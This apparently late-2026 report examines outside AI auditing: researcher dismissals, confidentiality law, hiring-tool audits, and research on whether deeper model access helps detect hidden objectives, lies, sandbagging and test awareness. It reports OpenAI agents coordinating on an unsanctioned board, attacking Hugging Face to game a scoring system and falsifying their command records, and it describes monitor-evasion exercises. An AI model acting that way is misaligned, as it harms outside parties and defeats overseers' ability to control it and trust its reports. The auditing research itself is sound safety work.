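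Korbak and Balesni described conversations in which OpenAI linked the decision to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied.

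OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns and repeated the company's commitment to embedding outside assessors. They did not specify the breach.

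Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the three allegedly shared. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, an engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong has good reason to tell METR very little. A written rule on what employees may discuss with auditors would help, as would a named person to ask when they are unsure. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

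### What the law lets the public read

European law mostly keeps audit findings between the assessor, the developer and the authorities. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and others involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It protects trade secrets, including source code, as well as investigations and national security. Article 31 requires the staff of notified bodies to observe professional secrecy, except towards the national authority that oversees those bodies.

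If a notified body finds that the stadium's face-recognition system misidentifies black visitors ten times as often as white ones, it can therefore refuse a certificate and explain the problem to that authority, but it can't simply post its report online. Article 78 still lets authorities issue warnings. It also makes an exception for cases covered by the EU's trade secrets directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. An assessor who relied on this exception would risk a court deciding that a high error rate was not wrongdoing.

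The public will be able to read more in Illinois, where the developer must publish a redacted copy of its yearly audit and retain the full report, as Levi and colleagues explain. Of the four rights, the law lets the developer redact the report and delay it by up to 30 days, but not approve the auditor's conclusions. But Illinois officials may learn less than their European counterparts because they have no clear right to the unredacted version. A better law would give regulators the full report and the public a redacted one, as California's experts recommended in November.

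Illinois also lets the company that the report may embarrass decide first what to redact, and nobody independent has to check its reasons before publication.

### Could a neutral reviewer settle disputes?

In a Financial Express opinion article, a start-up investor and corporate adviser suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication could enable harm. The evaluator would control its technical conclusions, and the record would give the reasons for any redactions and state whether there was any material disagreement.

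In the hospital example, the developer might want to remove everything about the disguised request, and the auditor might want to print the exact wording. A reviewer could allow "after we disguised the request" and withhold the rest. Judges do something similar when they read a disputed document in private before deciding whether the other side may see it. The review also helps the auditor, because people who discover an attack may underestimate how much their description would help a criminal.

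AI has a partial precedent for outside review of redactions. METR (2025) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the redactions in a later one. An outsider can evidently examine redacted passages without publishing them. But METR was reviewing Anthropic's reports, and it could hardly referee a dispute about a report it had written itself.

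A neutral reviewer would be one more person who could leak the secret. The reviewer would also need to be qualified and free of ties to the industry, and few people are both. If the developer chose and paid the reviewer, the argument about independence would start again. The proposal also covers only details that could enable harm, while the autumn dispute was mainly about trade secrets. A cybersecurity expert can judge whether a prompt is dangerous but may not know what a training method is worth to a competitor, or whether the public's interest in knowing about it should come first.

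A regulator or a court is better placed to make that last judgment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator already rules on platforms' trade-secret objections, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Department of Commerce review redactions that officials consider too broad. Where no law provides for this, a contract could name a reviewer before the audit begins, set a two-week deadline for each dispute, and let the auditor publish the undisputed parts immediately. In November, such a reviewer could have read the bottleneck analysis and told the public whether Anthropic had a good reason to remove it.

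## What access have outside auditors been given so far?

Auditors of hiring software in New York City can complete an audit using only a table of applicants and results. The three people who investigated OpenAI's agents in August 2026 read transcripts from about 1,300 agent runs, but could not query the model that produced most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised outsiders access like an employee's. By early December, Anthropic had announced such access for METR, while OpenAI had signed contracts for considerably less access.

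### New York's hiring audits

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, requires very little access. The auditor takes a hiring tool's past decisions and calculates the share of each group it selected, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each share by that of the most-selected group to get an "impact ratio". If the tool recommends 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6.

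The employer must publish a summary with these ratios, the number of applicants and the source of the data. The law sets no pass mark, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't stop the employer from using the tool, though it might help an applicant who sues for discrimination. The law doesn't entitle the auditor to see the model or its training data, or to interview the vendor's engineers. The employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

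Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for audits by 391 employers. They found 18 audits, and only 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer with no published audit has no such tool or has skipped the audit.

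The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters never reached the department. Applicants who have seen no notice are also unlikely to complain, since they may not know that software scored them.

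Giving auditors more access would not have solved this problem, because most of the employers had no published audit for anyone to improve.

### Testing frontier models before release

Developers of frontier models have mostly given outside testers access voluntarily, on terms that vary from one test to the next. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. It named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its testers. Access to a final candidate is valuable because a developer may keep training a model after outsiders have tested an early version.

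A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and listed what it had received:

- the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, both through a programming interface
- the model's raw reasoning text
- a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software for tests
- updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's safety claims

The list does not include the weights, internal activity or training data. METR could see what the model wrote while working on a task, but it depended on OpenAI's answers for much else. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post.

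Apollo Research, which looks for deception by models, describes what testers miss under such arrangements. If a model writes "this looks like a test" in its reasoning, anyone who can read that text can tell that it has recognised the test. If it recognises the test without writing this down, the evaluator needs to see its internal activity. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) notes that Anthropic has run such checks on its own models, and asks developers to give outside evaluators equivalent tools. Some joint projects have gone further than ordinary testing. In one, Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning text to see how its behaviour changed, which Apollo could not have done through a standard interface.

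Government institutes have had some of the deepest access. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given Britain's AI Security Institute versions of its models without safeguards, prototypes of new safeguards, and the reasoning text of the models that monitor for misuse. The institute was testing protections against biological misuse, so it needed to know how they worked as well as whether they blocked a particular question.

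Outside auditors are often short of time as well as access. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the biological abilities of OpenAI's Astra model before release, but received four. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work. The AEF-1 standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A biology laboratory can hardly design a new experiment in that time, so it will tend to reuse its existing tests.

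Testing with fewer safeguards also carries risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models exceeded the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI attributed the incidents to a combination of the test settings, the controls and the models' growing abilities. An evaluator who asks for a hacking model without safeguards therefore needs a secure place to run it.

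Auditors have occasionally worked for longer on a company's own safety systems. METR lists two three-week exercises, one on Anthropic's systems in March 2026 and one on OpenAI's in October. In each, a METR employee tried to defeat the software that monitors the company's internal agents, with help from a Redwood Research employee in the OpenAI exercise. Companies still took part voluntarily, and when METR reviewed risks at four developers in February and March 2026, it had to let any of them withdraw partway through, for any reason.

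### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other shared an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how a test's scoring system worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found and the terms on which they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked under a contract with METR.

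Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the investigation. California's SB 53 did not even require the company to report the incident, according to Goyal and colleagues, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow. The investigators therefore had to negotiate their access. On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

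- Which models took part, and was the company already using them internally?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

METR had published similar versions of the first six questions the day before, in a proposal for investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI also limited the period under investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later part of a break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. So the investigators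 could explain what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

The auditors worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The plan had been for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data.

| Visit | Agent transcripts they had | How complete the transcripts were |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 280 | The investigators could not tell |
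| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of the relevant activity, according to OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of activity on the main message board |

To check whether they had enough transcripts, the investigators picked messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, they could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and then supplied a much broader set of transcripts. On the third visit, the investigators identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages.

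The additional transcripts changed the report. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified the record of some of their commands. If the work had ended after two days, the report would have relied on transcripts that OpenAI had selected and that covered less than a third of the activity. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose them to mislead anyone. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, a reasonable first step, but one that missed many of the agents involved.

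The investigators could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from running experiments. For example, the transcripts showed that agents almost never considered alerting a human. With access to the model, the investigators could have tested whether it would report a problem if given an easy way to do so.

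They also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. They could question staff and spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free computing credits, of which the investigators used about $400,000. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 5 million, one search through all 1,300 would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes at the old limit and 16 minutes at the new one. The investigators ran 12 such searches, which would have taken more than 32 hours at the old limit.

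The three investigators could not read that much text in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to accept the attackers' own view of what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) observes that the same company funded the investigation, supplied the tool for it and was its subject.

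This criticism is fair. A rival's model would be less likely to be biased towards OpenAI's agents, but using one would normally mean sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. The investigators could perhaps have run an open-weight model on OpenAI's machines, if one was good enough. They could also have bought the credits with METR's own money. The $400,000 is less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026.

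OpenAI agreed that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It allowed them to publish 30 of the more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in their private report, and they paraphrased some of the others. They state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

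OpenAI published its own account of the incident on the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and checking it was outside their scope, so readers had to rely on OpenAI for how the company had responded.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

Two weeks after the report appeared, both companies promised much more access. Amodei said in an essay of 12 September that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators. Altman promised the same for OpenAI and said the evaluators should have "employee-like access". That would have addressed several of the problems in August, because employees don't normally have to negotiate seven questions before looking at a dataset.

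Later that month, President Trump met the leaders of AI companies and presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In this voluntary document, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices. They also promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions. NPR reports that the document signalled no government regulation for now.

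The accord covers more companies than the two chief executives' pledges, but its commitment on auditors is weaker. A developer could arguably honour it by hiring one firm to review its safety procedures for a few weeks. In November, OpenAI presented its new contracts as support for its commitments under the accord but, as thezvi noticed, did not mention Altman's promise.

### Faculty at Anthropic

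Within a week, Anthropic chose Accenture's Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, according to the company's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Faculty's staff are to attack the models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as intended. The staff should also be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about release, and talk directly to employees. They could then check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, which tests of a finished model can't show.

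The post gave no start date. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly for now.

Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In 2025 the two companies formed a partnership under which 30,000 people would train to use Claude and help Accenture's clients adopt it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. Accenture also sells a security product based on Claude. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, the finding could hurt sales at Accenture, its parent company. Accenture therefore does not seem to meet the open letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers.

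The arrangement is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and that Accenture would work with other developers. METR joined in October with employee-level access. In September it was planning to pay for any embedded work at Anthropic with its own money, so it should depend less on Anthropic than Faculty does.

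### OpenAI's four contracts

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, the assessors may see source code, training data, unreleased models and records from monitoring systems, as ITPro reports. That is far more than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. But each organisation has a separate subject:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | Main limits |
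|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can withhold information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No fixed period announced | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
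| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | No fixed period announced | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. It is an obvious subject because the agents in the July incident were trying to trick a scoring system. METR will be able to sample the model at several points in the run and choose its own experiments within the agreed limits. It could do the kind of work that the August investigators could not do with the deactivated model. However, the contract won't let METR carry out the company-wide survey of misbehaviour that its own proposal had called for.

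OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones. Each ground can be legitimate, but together they could cover much of what an investigator might ask for. Mother Jones also reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve individual members of the assessors' teams.

The restrictions on talking to staff give assessors less than employee-like access. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the messages OpenAI's staff send on Slack. Those messages might show that a team had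 noticed a problem weeks before it appeared in any report. They would also include much that is private or irrelevant, so a right to search particular channels might be a better compromise than access to everything.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. This is a reasonable way to run a pilot, though that is not what Altman promised. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge.

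thezvi notes another gap: none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the main task of the Illinois audits due from 2028. The assessors might come across a broken promise, but it would not be their job to look for one.

### What has started by December

OpenAI's programme had barely begun by early December. If Transluce started when it signed, its six weeks would end in late December, and Apollo's four months would last until mid-March 2027. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. METR may also carry out a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but its scope has yet to be agreed.

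METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It is hard to tell how much the new employee-level access contributed, because METR had reviewed several earlier Anthropic reports without it and the October review came out only five days after Anthropic announced the new terms. Faculty does not seem to have published any findings about Anthropic's models yet.

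## What can auditors find with deeper access that outside testing misses?

To learn what auditors miss, researchers build a fault into a model, or choose a task where they already know the right answer, and measure how well auditors do with different kinds of access. A real audit of a frontier model can't show what was missed, because nobody has a complete list of the model's faults.

In these experiments, access to the model's internals helps a lot with catching a developer that reports false outputs and with detecting familiar kinds of lie, but little with measuring bias. The results for hidden behaviours are mixed, and in the largest comparison of auditing tools, well-designed prompts did better than any tool that used the model's internals.

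### Trading access for data

Developers and auditors mostly argue about access, but auditors can also ask for more data or computing power. Goyal and colleagues varied all three together. They started with models that had a known property, such as the true size of a bias, and trained a probe to estimate it from what an auditor would see. They repeated this with different levels of access, numbers of queries and probe sizes, and recorded how well each combination did.

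A level curve connects the combinations of access and data that produce equally good audits, as a contour line on a map connects places at the same height. If one curve includes both little access with lots of data and more access with little data, the auditor can use more data to make up for less access, or the reverse.

The lie-detection task provides real points on such curves. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1. A score of 0.93 means that, given one lie and one honest reply, the probe rates the lie as more suspicious 93% of the time. In both columns below, the probe also receives the text of the reply and a summary of the word probabilities.

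| Language model | 3,000 conversations, no internal layers | 100 conversations, one internal layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 |

For Gemma, the two combinations gave almost the same result, so seeing one layer helped about as much as having 30 times as much data. For Mistral, a probe with one layer needed 180 conversations to match the result from 3,000 without it, a ratio of about 17 to 1.

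If an auditor pays $4 to collect and label each conversation, the conversations for Gemma cost $12,000 without access to the layer (3,000 conversations) and $400 with it (100 conversations), so access saves $11,600. A developer that wanted to keep the layer secret could reasonably offer to pay for the additional conversations instead. That would be a bad deal for an auditor testing Qwen, because even 3,000 conversations gave a score far below the one with access to one layer.

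An auditor can't tell in advance whether a new model will be more like Gemma or Qwen. Drawing the curve takes full access to a model and a set of known right answers, so researchers have to draw it beforehand for other models. The ratios may also understate the value of fresh data, because each model had only about 450 true-or-false statements to discuss, and the largest samples mostly added more conversations about the same statements.

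### Bias, false outputs and lies

Goyal and colleagues trained some of their small classifiers to treat two groups differently and others to treat them alike, to get a wide range of biases. More queries and a larger probe each helped far more than access to the internals. The larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10.

Going from 4 queries to 100 reduces sampling error to about a fifth. With 4 or 10 queries, access to the model's internals improved the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.02.

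Access mattered much more when the simulated developer cheated by sometimes reporting the model's response to a different input. This task used 1,500 small classifiers. Adding the raw score behind each yes-or-no answer raised the probe's average result from 0.50 to about 0.58, and adding the layer closest to the output raised it to about 0.64. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input raised the result to about 0.69. These averages include settings with as little as one query per model. Results improved little beyond about 100 queries per model.

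The layer closest to the input probably helps because it retains more information about what the model processed. If a hiring vendor substitutes another applicant's result, the internal activity will match that applicant's application instead of the one being tested. However, the simulated developer passed on this activity unaltered, and a more determined cheat might fabricate it too. Goyal and colleagues expect fabricating it to be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test this. A secure enclave could prevent the same fraud without revealing any layers.

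In the third task, a user asked one of four language models whether a simple statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model to answer honestly or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. The layer closest to the output raised the score by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor might therefore get most of the benefit from a single layer, and the developer would have to share much less than the whole model. But the benefit varied widely. With 3,000 conversations and a small probe, full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to spot from the text alone.

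Even a detector with a high score can raise many false alarms when lies are rare. A detector that scores 0.98 could catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If 1,000 of a million replies are lies, it would catch 900 lies and flag 49,950 honest replies. An auditor would need another way to tell which flagged replies are lies.

The probes did far worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. In one test, models gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because the user had expressed a harmful purpose. Even with full access, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. In another test, models falsely denied knowing an answer. Full access raised the probes' score from 0.63 to 0.87 on Qwen, but only from 0.54 to 0.56 on Llama. When the probes had access to internal layers, more training data slightly lowered their average score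 on new kinds of lie.

A likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive instead of the lie itself. This seriously limits their use in auditing frontier chatbots, because the most worrying lies are those a model tells without being instructed to.

Computing power, measured only by the size of the probe, made little difference to lie detection. A probe 25 times as large improved the score by at most 0.035, but even the largest probe had only about 30,000 parameters. None of the three tasks resembles searching the long transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. The first two also used toy classifiers, so their results are better evidence about which resource matters than about how accurate a real audit would be.

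### The 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested human auditors in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). During training, another model, called a reward model, often scores a language model's replies, and this reward model has quirks. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit such quirks and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

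Three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not.

Part of the investigation used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The researchers had trained the autoencoder on data that included the documents used to teach the model its objective. An outsider with the weights but not that data could not have built the same tool.

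The game is good evidence that deeper access can help, but it involved one model and only one team without that access. The teams' access differed in more than one way, so the result can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more. Differences in skill or luck could also have affected the result.

Outside testing could in principle have succeeded. Two ways of prompting the model outside its usual role as an assistant revealed information about the quirks in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. Even at the lower rate, 200 samples would have a 91% chance of containing at least one clue, although an auditor would still have to pick it out from the rest.

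That method failed on a later version of the model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to exploit similar quirks, such as recommending films or encouraging users to vote when this was irrelevant. After they trained the model further to hide the objective, both ways of prompting revealed almost nothing. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the replicated model admitted to exploiting the quirks 0% of the time under simple questioning.

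Looking inside the replicated model was more promising. A ready-made sparse autoencoder, not adapted to this model, contained a feature that was active both when the model exploited a quirk and when it read the documents describing the quirks. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they did not run another game with teams. They were unsure whether finding the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

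### When prompts did better than looking inside

Human auditing games are hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess.

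The agent could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 set-ups, making up to 10 guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text.

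The tools for inspecting a model's internals did worse overall. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. No tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group.

Individual runs help explain why. In one group of models biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. A sparse autoencoder pointed it towards features about regulation and raised the number of successful runs to 8, but two of the prompting tools raised it to 15. In other cases, the agent had a useful clue but did not understand it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about programming-problem formats, but the agent kept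 asking general questions about puzzles and code.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar result for models that kept a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender. Tools for looking inside the model helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but prompting techniques worked best in all three settings.

Prompting needs only black-box access, but several of the best techniques require the auditor to write part of the model's reply or to use the model without the normal chat format. A public chatbot may not allow this, so an auditor could need the developer's cooperation even for a black-box test. The developer would still reveal much less than if it shared the model's internal activity.

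Whether access to a model's internals helps an auditor also depends on how truthful the model's explanations are. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions using simple hidden rules. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some were not trained to explain it, and others confidently gave a false rule. An AI auditor saw 10 of a model's decisions and had to predict the others, sometimes with the model's explanation or a tool for inspecting its internals.

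When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool for examining a model's internals. When they were missing or false, calculating which parts of the input had influenced each decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other tools, including sparse autoencoders, provided no reliable benefit. In the hiring example, an auditor gains little from the internals if the model's explanation correctly cites an employment gap as the reason for rejecting an applicant, but gains more if it falsely cites a lack of experience.

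Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on this gain. If a tool adds *I* nats of information about the model's next decision to what the auditor already knows, it can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(*I*/2). A fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. A tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the model's answers and explanations already contain everything the tool could reveal, *I* is zero and the tool cannot improve accuracy. So an experiment can exaggerate the value of looking inside the model if it compares a good tool with an auditor who has not asked good questions.

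### Using the training data and retraining the model

Deeper access also lets auditors examine the training data and train the model further. These methods have done well in several experiments where studying the model's internals gave mixed results.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it has learned. On the AuditBench models, it identified hidden behaviours better than all the tools that prompt a model or examine its internals. However, Kutsyk and Zieliński found in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) that it entirely missed some behaviours in their tests and confidently reported wrong ones. Their method, which also uses the model's fine-tuning data, detected all seven behaviours they had planted and roughly halved the rate of false reports. An auditor would still need to check any reported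 behaviour, because a model trained to report on itself can describe behaviours it doesn't have.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits could not detect a model's secret loyalty to a politician unless the auditors already knew which politician it favoured. Checks of the training data, however, did identify suspicious examples.

Training can also reveal what a model is able to do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to use prompts, transcripts and probes, and classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged the other three. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.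 Random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

One technique that relies on deeper access still worked well for measuring a model's full capability. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every model that had been holding back. Some honest models improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. That matters less to an auditor who wants to know whether a model can break into a hospital's network, because the auditor needs to know how capable the model is at its best, even if nobody can establish why it did worse before.

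The game's results are limited because the researchers trained the models directly to underperform. This kind of underperformance may be harder to detect than a habit that develops by accident, and easier to remove by training than underperformance a model chooses for its own reasons.

### When a model can tell it is being tested

Outside testing is reliable only if testers get the same answers users would. The answers will differ if the developer substitutes others, and they can differ if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model had so often stated that it was being tested.

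A model that detects it is being tested might behave well because it is being watched or, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out, behave badly because it believes a simulation has no real consequences.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognise the test. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, that a safe model always passes a certain test, and that an unsafe one fails it 80% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 2%. Now suppose an unsafe model usually recognises the test and fails only 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe is still about 9%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) makes the same point in general terms and concludes that auditors should also look at the model's internal activity.

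Auditors can train a probe to distinguish tests from real use by reading the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the model carries information about whether it is being tested, even if it never mentions this. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence that noticing a test, representing it internally and changing behaviour because of it can vary partly independently of each other. A successful probe would be a reason to distrust a test that found no problems, but not proof that the model behaved differently.

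Current methods are also unreliable at detecting when a model knows it is being tested but doesn't say so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to leave this awareness out of its written reasoning but signal it with a symbol in its answer. The researchers could then check their readings of the model's internals against the symbol. They tried ten probes, 22 versions of another method for reading the model's layers, and a tool that describes internal activity in words. The methods were unreliable even in this simplified setting, so full access to a frontier model would not guarantee that an auditor could tell when it had silently recognised a test.

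Records of ordinary use can also help auditors. If a model refuses to help with cyberattacks in every test but sometimes helps customers with them, an auditor can find the discrepancy in the logs without examining the model's internal layers. An outsider with only a chat window would have no such records to compare with the test results.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments all show that asking a model about its faults is a poor test once it has learned to conceal them. Their results differ on how much access to the model's internals adds to well-designed prompts, partly because the auditors had different questions to answer. Goyal and colleagues trained their probes on labelled examples of lies, so the target was specified in advance. The AuditBench agent had to work out from scratch what was wrong with a model, and a list of active features is much less helpful when nobody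 knows which ones matter.

The auditor's skill also matters. The AuditBench agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model now more than a year old, and it often misread its clues or ignored a useful tool. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of both. The human teams in the 2025 game may have been better at following up a strange feature, but one game with one unsuccessful team is weak evidence compared with AuditBench's 56 models and hundreds of runs per tool.

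"Deeper access" can also mean very different things. The team that succeeded in the 2025 game had the training data as well as the weights, and later experiments suggest that the data could have made a large difference. Methods that use the data or retrain the model have found planted behaviours that questioning missed. An experiment that gives auditors only the model's internal activity can't measure what they would gain from other kinds of access.

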